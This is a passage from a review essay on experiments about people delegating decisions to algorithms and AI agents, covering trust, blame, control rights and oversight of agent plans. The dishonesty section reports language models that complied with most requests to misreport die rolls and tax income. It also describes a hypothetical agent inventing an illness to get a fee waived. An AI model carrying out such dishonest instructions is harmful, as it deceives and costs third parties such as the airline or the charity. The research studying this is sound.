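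Participants were willing to delegate to the AI, but they chose the wrong photographs. Among the easier photographs, they delegated more as the difficulty rose. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could classify, the delegation rate stayed at about 18% regardless of difficulty. People didn't recognise when they most needed help. Fügener and colleagues call the ability they lacked metaknowledge, the knowledge of what one knows.

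A second experiment tested this explanation with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group was advised to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. For another group, the system delegated those photographs automatically. Compared with a group that decided without help, advice raised accuracy by 1.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and automatic delegation raised it by 2.7 points. Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone. The rule was sound and people followed it, but their certainty was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the unaided group, 13% of the answers that people kept and rated 4 were wrong.

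If people are this poor at sorting photographs, users who decide whether to approve each action may not do much better. Standing rules are easier to apply because they sort actions by kind, and users can tell a payment from a search without metaknowledge.

The AI's success at delegating supports Horvitz's idea that a system should act when confident and ask when unsure, but it depended on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy. The classifier's confidence scores implied that it would get about 77 of the 100 photographs right, and it did. An agent with less reliable confidence would ask about the wrong actions. Good calibration on photographs also doesn't show whether an agent can detect that it has misunderstood a request.

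### Why the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because some experiments compare the algorithm with the participant and others compare it with another person. When participants can do the task themselves, overconfidence and the control premium both favour keeping it. In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2022), participants could make investments themselves or delegate them to a robo-advisor that always made the choice with the highest expected payment. They delegated in only about 40% of cases, even when they were deciding on someone else's behalf. The Mannheim investors, who could not invest for themselves, were more willing to use an algorithm that had only a slight advantage.

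Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that people were more likely to bet on the statistical model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts than when it was their own, though these were separate experiments. But seeing the model's forecasts still made people less likely to bet on it when the alternative was another participant, so pride and the wish for control cannot be the whole explanation.

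Feedback also changes the result. Before participants had seen any forecasts, they had more confidence in the model than in themselves, which makes the paper easier to reconcile with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), whose title describes the opposite preference. Logg and colleagues point out that the influential evidence for aversion comes from people who had seen an algorithm err. More feedback may then restore some of the lost trust. In Mannheim, support for the algorithm fell over the first few rounds and recovered as the evidence accumulated, whereas the admissions officers made one final choice after 15 forecasts. A user who drops an agent after its first error doesn't see the later results that could change her mind.

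People's confidence in their own ability also affects whether they delegate. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than within five percentiles. Those participants chose the model less often. They were no less confident in the model, but they were more confident in themselves, averaging 3.2 on a five-point scale against 2.7 for participants with harder targets. So people may keep the easy parts of a job for themselves, even where an agent would do them more accurately.

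The kind of task also matters. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people preferred their friends' recommendations to an algorithm's for books, films and jokes, but agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from a computer. Rebooking a flight involves both kinds of judgment, so the traveller might let an agent compare fares but still want to word the apology to her client herself.

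These differences make it doubtful that people have a general tendency to avoid algorithms. There is better evidence that some people abandon an algorithm too quickly after seeing it make mistakes, particularly if they can do the task themselves and have seen little of its past performance.

### From fixed algorithms to language models

In most of these experiments, the system people could delegate to was simple by current standards. The admissions model was a statistical formula published in 2015, the Mannheim algorithm applied one rule of probability, and Fügener and colleagues collected their first results in August 2018 with a classifier that could only label images. None of these systems could follow instructions in ordinary language or choose its own steps.

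Findings about people are more likely to apply to current agents than findings about the machines. A better model does not by itself make users better judges of their own knowledge, and there is no obvious reason it would weaken their wish to have the final say. But it changes how much both matter. As the AI's lead grows, people can improve on it in fewer cases, so someone who keeps tasks for the pleasure of deciding loses more by doing so. How people will react to errors is harder to predict. They may forgive an agent that explains a mistake fluently, or they may expect more of it and be more disappointed.

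Experiments from 2025 and 2026 more closely resemble what users of agents do. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) had participants delegate in a game where group members decide whether to contribute to a common fund and can keep their own money only if the fund reaches a target. As the title indicates, participants had to program the delegate, so they were responsible for its instructions as well as the decision to use it. The researchers wanted to identify what "may get lost in translation" when people hand such choices to algorithms. Anyone who writes a standing rule for an agent faces this problem too, but the admissions officers didn't, because their model was ready-made.

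Delegation also affects the people the delegator deals with. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes research in which more than 3,000 people played five two-player games for real money and an AI could make some of the choices. In one of them, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The article reports that trust suffered when people knew an AI was involved. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people may also behave less honestly when a machine acts for them. The forecasting and photograph experiments could not have detected either effect, because only the participant stood to gain or lose.

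## Laboratory experiments on blame and dishonesty when machines act

People affected by a decision may blame whoever made it, so a decision-maker has a reason to delegate even if the delegate is no better at the task. If the client blames the traveller's agent for the wrong arrival time, the mistake harms the traveller less, and she may check less carefully next time. She may also let an agent do things that she would be ashamed to do herself. Experimenters measure blame by letting the person affected by a decision change the decision-maker's pay. They measure dishonesty by paying people for reports that they could falsify.

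### Blame between people

Research on human delegates provides a baseline for studies of machines. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied a game in which one player could divide a sum fairly or unfairly, or leave that choice to someone else. Other players could then punish. Delegating shifted responsibility to the delegate, and this was a strong motive for delegating. A measure of responsibility also predicted punishment better than measures based on a dislike of inequality, which suggests that people punish whoever they think caused an unfair result, not simply whoever profits from it.

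A delegate can absorb blame without having any real power. Oexl and Grossman (2013) gave some intermediaries only a choice between two unfair outcomes. Dictators who acted selfishly through an intermediary received less punishment than those who acted directly, and earned more. The powerless intermediary received more punishment than when the dictator chose an unfair outcome directly, but not if all she could do was start a random draw. People apparently blame a delegate for choosing, even when she had no fair option. An AI agent also chooses, but people cannot punish it by taking away money, so blame may not shift to it in the same way.

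### An experiment with matched delegates

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from blame. In the 2021 version of the paper, they describe how Lufthansa's fares rose after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the head of Germany's cartel office responded that companies "can't hide behind algorithms".

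The 149 participants, at a German university, first had five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles. Each puzzle showed three patterns, and participants had to pick the fourth from four options by looking only at the circles, ignoring colours and other symbols. The researchers chose a visual task because people find it hard to believe that a computer will fail at arithmetic. Participants got 4.2 puzzles wrong on average.

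Each participant then chose whether her own answers or a delegate's would count. One group could delegate to another participant and the other to an algorithm, which had no name, voice or human appearance. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many errors as the people in the room and showed participants a chart of either the algorithm's or the other people's results, so that both kinds of delegate looked equally skilled. The computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and a different participant received extra money only if that answer was correct.

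Finally, participants judged the person whose decision affected their own pay. Without knowing what that person had done, they chose an amount of up to €4 to add or subtract in each of four possible cases (own work or delegated work, success or failure). Only the amount for the case that had occurred took effect. The table gives the average adjustments in euro cents.

| Available delegate | Outcome | Used own work | Delegated |
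|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Success | +202.8 | +209.4 |
| Another participant | Failure | +72.9 | +82.6 |
| Algorithm | Success | +237.8 | +270.0 |
| Algorithm | Failure | +85.3 | +129.6 |

All the averages are rewards, so "avoiding punishment" here means losing less of a bonus. People whose algorithm failed received about 44 cents more on average than people who failed by their own work, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). The other three differences between delegated and own work were not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine, unlike delegating to a person, helps people escape punishment for a bad outcome.

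The data support this only weakly. The researchers compared delegated work with people's own work within each group, but they did not test whether the algorithm's 44-cent advantage was larger than the human delegate's 10-cent advantage. A rough calculation from their p-values suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Delegating to an algorithm that succeeded also earned about 32 cents more than succeeding alone. Participants may therefore have slightly favoured anyone who used the algorithm, whether it succeeded or failed, rather than excusing its failures in particular.

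The lack of a clear benefit from a human delegate is compatible with Bartling and Fischbacher's findings. Their dictators could profit from an unfair choice, so delegating could hide a selfish motive. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, delegators gained nothing when a stranger lost money, and a failure was an honest mistake. The traveller's wrong arrival time is closer to this second case.

Participants did not seem to expect leniency either. In the algorithm group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of puzzles people thought they had got wrong predicted delegation, as did, to a lesser extent, their dislike of risk.

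### Delegating to escape responsibility

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers conflicts with this result. Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, found that people hesitated to give a machine tasks that affected others, and that observers were relatively critical of those who did. Neither trust in the machine nor its perceived usefulness explained the pattern. The 2018 task was mathematical, and the observers were impartial, whereas the judges in the later experiment had their own money at stake. Either difference might explain the conflict.

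A much larger experiment found that people prefer a machine for some moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between two real donations, which would buy either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could decide themselves or delegate to an AI or another participant, and those who delegated would never learn the outcome.

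Among 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In larger German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person. Most people decided for themselves, but the preference for the AI held in both countries and did not depend on age, gender or ethnicity.

Hüholt and Szech think that people delegate to AI to shed responsibility. To test this, they made the decision hypothetical for some participants. If they are right, people should delegate more often when the decision is real. This held with an AI delegate, to which 29.7% delegated the real decision and 25.9% the hypothetical one. With a human delegate, however, the rate was lower for the real decision (15.9%) than for the hypothetical one (20.7%), which the researchers had not predicted. The wish to shed responsibility therefore can't be the whole explanation,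 since people could also have passed responsibility to another person.

The researchers also suggest that people persuade themselves that the AI is more capable because this gives them an excuse for delegating. Participants who could delegate a real decision to an AI rated its abilities at 2.81 on a five-point scale, against 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical. Those offered a human delegate rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The difference in the AI group is small, and people may instead have assumed that researchers would not let an incompetent AI give away real money. The reasons students gave for delegating are equally ambiguous. Of those who chose the AI, 44% said it would decide better and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Of the few who chose a person, 44% mentioned responsibility. Either those who chose the AI trusted its judgment, or they preferred not to admit that they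 wanted to hand over responsibility.

Delegators also reported feeling less responsible, by about 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and by a further 0.24 points if the delegate was an AI. But people chose whether to delegate, so those who cared less about the decision may have delegated more. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports an experiment in which people were instead assigned a human or machine partner, and the two jointly divided money. The type of partner made no detectable difference to how responsible or guilty people felt.

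Observers' judgments are mixed as well. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that when somebody followed selfish advice, people attributed slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one (average scores of 35.7 and 37.8). An agent that acts may draw more blame than an adviser does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used invented stories in which one party gave instructions and another carried out a hack. In the stories with a medium level of agency, readers put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. These results fit the idea that people mainly blame whoever carries out the act. But nobody lost anything in these invented scenarios, and a client who has lost an hour may be less forgiving than a reader.

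Choosing to delegate may not in itself bother other people much. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants played economic games in which a language model made the other player's decision, either because it had been randomly assigned to do so or because that player had delegated to it. Participants were about equally generous in both cases.

### Instructions that leave room for cheating

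Hüholt and Szech's donors gained only relief by delegating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave participants a financial reason to lie. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each one, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

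The researchers assigned 597 people either to report for themselves or to instruct a simple program through one of three interfaces. In a second study with 801 people, those given an interface could choose to use it or report for themselves. The results for people who delegated were nearly the same in both studies, and the table gives approximate figures for both.

| Interface | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Share honest |
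|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reported the ten rolls herself | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Wrote what to report for each number from one to six | Every rule matched the roll | 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | The set in which reports always matched | 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The accuracy end of the dial | 15% |

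Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that lying is morally uncomfortable, because most people want to see themselves as honest and want others to see them that way. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one, whereas someone who turns the dial towards profit only names a result. The program then set a target between 35 and 60 and changed individual reports at random until they added up to it. The participant never picked a false number, so she could tell herself that she had asked for profit and the program had worked out the rest. Open delegation, in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, spared her from specifying any of the steps, including the dishonest ones.

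The size of the effect is harder to interpret because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. People who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed share. Participants probably didn't choose at random, and the result held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial to refer only to how far the program should prioritise profit. But anyone who chose the middle out of indecision counted as a partial cheat, and the rules interface had no equally easy compromise. The dial may have made cheating easier partly because it offered many small degrees of cheating.

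Deniability also doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected. It may be because people who write a rule decide once, before any roll, whereas people who report their own rolls must lie each time. The researchers also asked about participants' moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the idea that delegating makes dishonesty morally easier is based on what people chose, not on how they said they felt. People also did not seek out the vaguer interfaces, since about half delegated whichever interface they had.

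### What delegates did with dishonest instructions

Köbis and colleagues next tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people usually instruct AI agents. They had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a machine to report the die rolls. By the writers' own classification, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the 85% for the dial. They found no reliable sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

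The instructions people gave to humans and machines differed less than how the two carried them out. Both humans and language models nearly always obeyed a request for honesty. When the instructions asked for full cheating, many of the 975 human delegates reported honestly, even though the researchers paid them to comply. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. The difference remained when the researchers gave machines the instructions meant for humans and vice versa, so it came from the delegates and not from how people had addressed them.

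In a second task, where the harm was more concrete, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. This time people asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human delegates, intending machines to declare 82.9% of income on average and humans 85.0%. The models complied with about 60% of requests for full cheating, down from about 95% in the die task. Humans complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks.

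Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models. The most effective warning specifically prohibited misreporting die rolls under any circumstances, and it worked best at the end of the user's message. A dishonest user is unlikely to add that warning, so somebody else would have to foresee the lie and add the prohibition. A rule that an agent may never pay for anything is much easier to write in advance than a rule against every possible false statement.

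People can also get dishonest results by choosing a dishonest delegate. In a supplementary study, participants who saw several agents' past reports preferred the dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people similarly picked the human delegates who would give away the least. The paper's own experiment found more cooperation when artificial agents played. But it used a collective-risk game, in which a selfish delegate may cost its owner money, whereas in the die task only the experimenters lost money.

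### From die rolls to everyday agents

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to get the airline's change fee waived, and it falsely writes that she has been ill. She did not ask for a lie, but the result she wanted was hard to get honestly. The experiments suggest that some people would give such an instruction more readily than they would write the lie themselves. The 85% who moved the dial away from accuracy are a poor guide to how many would do so, because the dial labelled profit and accuracy as opposites and participants could see that they were giving up one for the other. Most people who give an agent a vague goal are probably saving effort and have not thought about dishonest ways to reach it.

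The written instructions are closer to how people use agents, and they produced much less cheating. But reporting a die roll is so simple that a vague request would have been odd. Getting a fee waived takes several messages and some persuasion, which leaves an agent more room to choose a dishonest method. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm, advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price fixing.

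Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die. A waived fee of 80 euros is a stronger temptation, but being caught would also have worse consequences, and an agent's messages leave a record. It isn't clear whether people would cheat more or less in that situation. Participants also gave only one instruction and never had to deal with its consequences. The traveller can read what her agent wrote, and once she has seen it invent an illness, she can no longer claim not to know what "get the fee waived" may lead to. She might then write a more careful instruction or stop reading the messages.

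The norm was also unusually clear, since any report other than the number the die showed was false. In a complaint to an airline, people disagree about when emphasis becomes deception. That makes excuses easier to find, so self-deception could be more common outside the laboratory, but some of what an agent writes in such unclear cases would not be wrong.

The findings about machine delegates have aged faster than those about people. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to warnings, so refusals do not necessarily improve with each generation. The researchers' point about volume depends less on the model. If delegation becomes easy and frequent, total cheating can rise even when each person is no more dishonest than before. However, 74% of participants in the last two sets of experiments said they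 would rather do the task themselves in future.

Requiring the user to approve each action would make the lie visible but not necessarily stop it. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran online experiments in which a person could correct a machine's unethical decision. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, people left the decision alone when it benefited them. A permission prompt that shows the traveller the invented illness therefore protects the airline only if she is willing to pay the 80 euros.

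## Experiments that compare advising with acting

Someone who won't let an agent book her flight may doubt that the system is any good, or she may object only to its acting without her. Researchers can tell these reasons apart by giving everyone the same system and changing only what it may do by itself.

### A pricing algorithm that recommends or decides

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, did this with 300 participants at laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each participant ran a firm that competed with one other participant's firm. In every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 talers, the experiment's currency. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheaper firm if it charged 4 talers or less, and firms with the same price split the customers equally.

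If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 talers. If one charged 3 and the other charged 4, the firm charging 3 earned 180 and its competitor earned nothing, but the competitor could retaliate in the next round. Participants played five games against changing opponents and did not know in advance when a game would end. The first game lasted 56 rounds and the last 21.

The algorithm learned its strategy in simulated markets. It starts at a price of 4 and stays there as long as both firms charge 4. If either firm charges anything else, it drops to 1, and it returns to 4 only after both firms have charged 1 in the same round. If both firms use it, they therefore charge 4 throughout, which is the best joint result for them and the worst for their customers.

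A third of the participants had no algorithm and set every price themselves. In the Recommendation group, participants decided at the start of each game whether to receive the algorithm's advice. If they did, its price was filled in for them, and they could change it in any round. In the Outsourcing group, participants decided at the start of each game whether to hand over pricing until the game ended. If they did, they still saw every price and clicked through every round, but they could not change anything.

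On average, participants signed up for the recommendations 82% of the time and handed over pricing 53% of the time. The rates for single games ranged from 45% to 86%. People in both groups saw each price before it took effect, so the 29-percentage-point gap comes from the right to change it. This fits the prediction that people want more control over a system that acts than over an equally good adviser. In surveys, shoppers express a similar preference for advice.

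A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that participants can ignore a recommendation, but once they hand over a whole game they can't change plan, however the opponent behaves. But caution about the opponent can't justify all the refusals. Participants saw average earnings from an earlier experiment: if both firms used the algorithm, each earned 2,120 talers; if neither did, each earned 1,313; and if only one did, it earned 1,190 and its competitor 1,577. On those figures, anyone who saw more than an 18% chance that the other firm would use the algorithm should have used it too. Normann and colleagues asked people in the Outsourcing group to estimate that chance after each game, and the average estimate was 38% even if the opponent had not used it.

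Participants who signed up for advice did not always follow it. When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, they charged 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. If they followed all its recommendations about that often, its price took effect in roughly 40% to 65% of decisions in the Recommendation group, compared with 53% in the Outsourcing group. People were far more willing to sign up for the algorithm's advice than to let it set their prices, but the advice may not have determined any more of those prices.

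### What the algorithm did to prices

Normann and colleagues expected the algorithm to raise prices in both groups. The table shows the average market price (the lower of the two firms' prices) in talers.

| Game | No algorithm | Recommendation | Outsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Last | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

At first, only the Outsourcing group charged more than people without an algorithm. By the last game, people without an algorithm had learned to keep prices high together, and both other groups charged less.

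In the Outsourcing group, the problem came from people who did not use the algorithm but faced someone who did. They had practised against it and could recognise its behaviour. In 44 of 127 such markets, the non-user charged 3 when the algorithm charged 4, dropped to 1 while it retaliated, and undercut it again when it returned to 4. This strategy earns the non-user 180 talers in one round and 30 in the next, an average of 105, less than the 120 she would get by always charging 4. The algorithm's user averages 15. In practice, users who faced this strategy earned about 21 talers a round, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets.

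Normann and colleagues think the undercutters cared more about beating their opponents than about their own earnings, since everyone had practised against the algorithm and had information about its past results. But the practice lasted only 15 rounds, and some undercutters may have misjudged the strategy because a gain of 180 talers is easier to notice than an average loss of 15 a round.

People responded to such losses by using the algorithm less. Its use fell by about five percentage points per game in the Outsourcing group and by about two in the Recommendation group. In the forecasting experiments, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Here the algorithm worked as designed, but its users lost money because competitors could predict it. An AI agent that negotiates by a fixed rule could lose its user's confidence in the same way.

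People in the Recommendation group could override the algorithm, and they often did so at a bad time. After one firm breaks the pattern, the algorithm recommends a price of 1 until both firms have charged 1 in the same round. Participants charged more than 1 in 32% to 43% of the rounds in which the algorithm recommended it, perhaps because 1 seemed too low, and this delayed the return to 4. When both firms had signed up for recommendations, each earned about 69 talers a round, compared with the 120 they would have earned by following every recommendation.

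The right to override was so expensive partly because the game left little to correct. If both firms used the algorithm, human judgment could not improve the result. The traveller's agent might book the wrong date, so the right to override could be much more useful to her. But an override that looks sensible by itself can still disrupt later steps, for instance if she switches to an earlier flight after the agent has booked a taxi to meet the later one.

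### How small a right is enough

Participants in the pricing experiment could either change the result freely or not change it at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), by the same researchers as the admissions experiment, tested partial rights to change a result. Participants forecast the percentile scores of 20 real high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model, and they knew that its forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

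Before forecasting, participants chose between relying entirely on their own forecasts and using the model's. The researchers paid participants for accuracy and varied how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts. The table shows how many chose the model in a laboratory experiment and in a larger online one.

| Right to change the model's forecasts | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
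| None | 32% | 47% |
| Each forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Each forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

People who could adjust a model's forecasts by up to two percentiles were nearly as likely to choose the model as people who could adjust them by up to ten. A change of two percentiles does almost nothing to correct a model with an average error of 17.5. If people wanted the final say mainly to fix mistakes, the larger limit should have been clearly more attractive. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but do not much care how much. Participants also used only part of the control they had, changing forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles when the limit was two and 5 when it was ten.

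People want some control over forecasts whether they come from a machine or a person. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, letting participants adjust each forecast by up to five percentiles raised the share who would use an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%. It raised the share who would use another person's forecasts by a similar amount, from 21% to 41%. Part of the resistance to an agent that acts by itself may therefore be resistance to any decision people can't adjust, including one made by a person.

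A third experiment tested whether the effect survives feedback. The researchers assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, to adjust them by up to ten percentiles, or to adjust them freely. After ten forecasts, everyone learned how large the errors had been and chose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and 30% of them now chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had started with the unchanged forecasts. Adjusting the forecasts may have taught people to respect the model. Another possible reason is that people who couldn't adjust the forecasts had made none of their own, so they had never seen how far off they would be.

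Limiting the adjustments also preserved accuracy. In the second round, people who chose to adjust forecasts by up to ten percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, about the same as people who used the unchanged model. Those who chose to adjust freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves by 24.5. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that limits could do harm where people have important information that the model lacks. For example, the traveller may know that her client is always late, and the agent has no access to that information.

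This finding is worrying for the design of agents because a company could make people more willing to delegate by giving them control too limited to protect them. If the traveller can change only the greeting in an email, she may feel in charge of a message that still goes to the wrong client. She would have more of the control people seem to want, but her chance of catching the error, which is what matters in the checking formula, would not rise.

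The pricing and forecasting experiments both support the idea that people value having the final say, but neither tested it with a current AI agent. Being able to adjust a number slightly may not reassure someone who worries that an agent will contact the wrong person or spend money without being asked to.

### Checking the plan and checking the steps

A user can judge an agent's work by reading its plan before it acts, which is close to taking advice, or by inspecting each action as the agent proposes it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two in a study of 248 online participants, using an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model.

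For each of six everyday tasks, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups, which could edit the plan, check the steps, do both or do neither. Participants who checked the steps could approve each proposed action, give feedback on it or specify a different one. The agent could act in every group, so the experiment compares degrees of supervision, not strictly advice with action.

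The researchers had identified flaws in three of the plans beforehand. The second column of the table shows how many people in the group with no involvement said they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The other columns show how often the task ended correctly in each group.

| Task | Trusted the plan | No involvement | Checked steps | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
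| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 89% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Card repayment (flawed plan) | 79% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair (flawed plan) | 90% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms (sound plan) | 94% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flight (sound plan) | 87% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan, whether the agent went on to succeed almost every time or never. He and colleagues think the plans misled people by looking plausible, since each had a clear structure and covered most of what the user asked for. One participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

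The currency task shows how this happened. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both transactions under one main step, but the software turned each main step into a single action, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two would have fixed this. Participants had learned the rule in a tutorial, but few of those who could edit the plan got a correct result.

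To an ordinary reader, though, that plan was fine. It failed because of a rule peculiar to the software, which a traveller reading an agent's itinerary would not need to know. The researchers' measure of misplaced trust also has a problem, because it depends on how experts rated the plan and not on whether the agent completed the task correctly. It counts the 79% who trusted the card-repayment plan as mistaken, although the agent completed that task correctly for 78% of the people who left it alone. It also counts the 81% who trusted the Japan plan as correct, although the agent nearly always failed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people can't recognise a bad plan, and better evidence that a convincing plan is little help in predicting whether the agent will succeed.

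Involvement had no consistent effect on the results. Averaged over the six tasks, the four groups got between 47% and 56% right, and the differences were not significant. Editing the plan helped slightly on the currency exchange task but clearly hurt results on the alarm task, where the agent's plan was already correct. He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, so editing may have done a little more harm than these results show.

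Checking the steps helped most with the trip to Japan. Under the plan, the user was supposed to select an itinerary, but the agent tended to pick one that did not match the request. Without checks, 94% of these trips went wrong, and with checks of the steps alone, 77% did. The checks prevented only about 18% of the failures, even though participants could see the agent's choice and replace it before it took effect. That is far below the 80% catch rate of the careful reviewer in the theory of checking, but participants had little at stake, since the trip was hypothetical and a correct result earned only five pence.

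Each kind of check also missed errors that arose at other stages. People who read the plan for Japan could not see a choice that the agent had yet to make. In the currency task, people who checked only the steps could correct the purchase of euros but could not add the missing sale, and none of them succeeded. A user who can see only one stage may therefore miss an error at another, even if she checks carefully.

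Supervision did not make people's trust more accurate either. Participants were about as likely to judge the finished work correctly whether or not they had taken part, and their general trust in the agent did not differ significantly between groups. Involvement at either stage lowered people's confidence in that stage, and those who edited plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Participants with experience of automated assistants trusted the agent more but were slightly worse at judging whether a task had ended correctly.

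Of the three experiments, only He and colleagues' tested whether people spot errors in a sequence of steps by a language-model agent, but the agent is far from current. Even with a sound plan, it failed in 235 of 717 cases, usually because it filled in a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. A better agent would make fewer such errors, leaving users with fewer steps to fix and more correct steps that they could spoil. The remaining errors might also be harder to notice, such as a reasonable-looking booking that conflicts with something the user said earlier. Deployed products record how often users reject plans and single actions, but these rates do not show how many errors users let through. To measure that, researchers would need to plant errors in both the plans and the later steps of a current agent.

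## Studies of reversibility, stakes and who sees the action

According to the theory of checking, what people delegate should depend on whether they can undo the action, how much is at stake and who will see it. The studies that test this are small, and none varies all three properties separately with real users. They show more clearly which actions people want to approve than why people want to approve them.

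### Twenty students and five tasks

Pochampally and colleagues watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. Each completed five everyday tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures. The table shows the averages for three measures, with the researchers' labels for stakes and reversibility.

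| Task | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

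Students wanted to approve the agent's actions significantly more in the email task than in any other. They also trusted it significantly less in that task than in any other except the schedule task. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust task by task rather than once for the whole agent. But trust hardly varied among the other four tasks, so the data fit a simpler description equally well: students trusted the agent about the same amount except when it sent an email.

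OpenClaw sent that email without showing it to the students first. When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. The ratings are therefore partly a reaction to one version of one program, as the researchers acknowledge. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so the email was always the first action that reached anyone else, and students may have been less surprised by later actions.

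Students could ask for approval by answering 5 on a rating scale without having to read approval prompts later. The average of 4.65 therefore shows how much they disliked this email going out unseen, but not how much time they would spend to prevent it. Pochampally and colleagues argue that real emails would produce a stronger reaction, since students objected even though they knew the message would only reach a test account. That is plausible, although some students may have answered as they thought a careful person should.

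### Delegation regret

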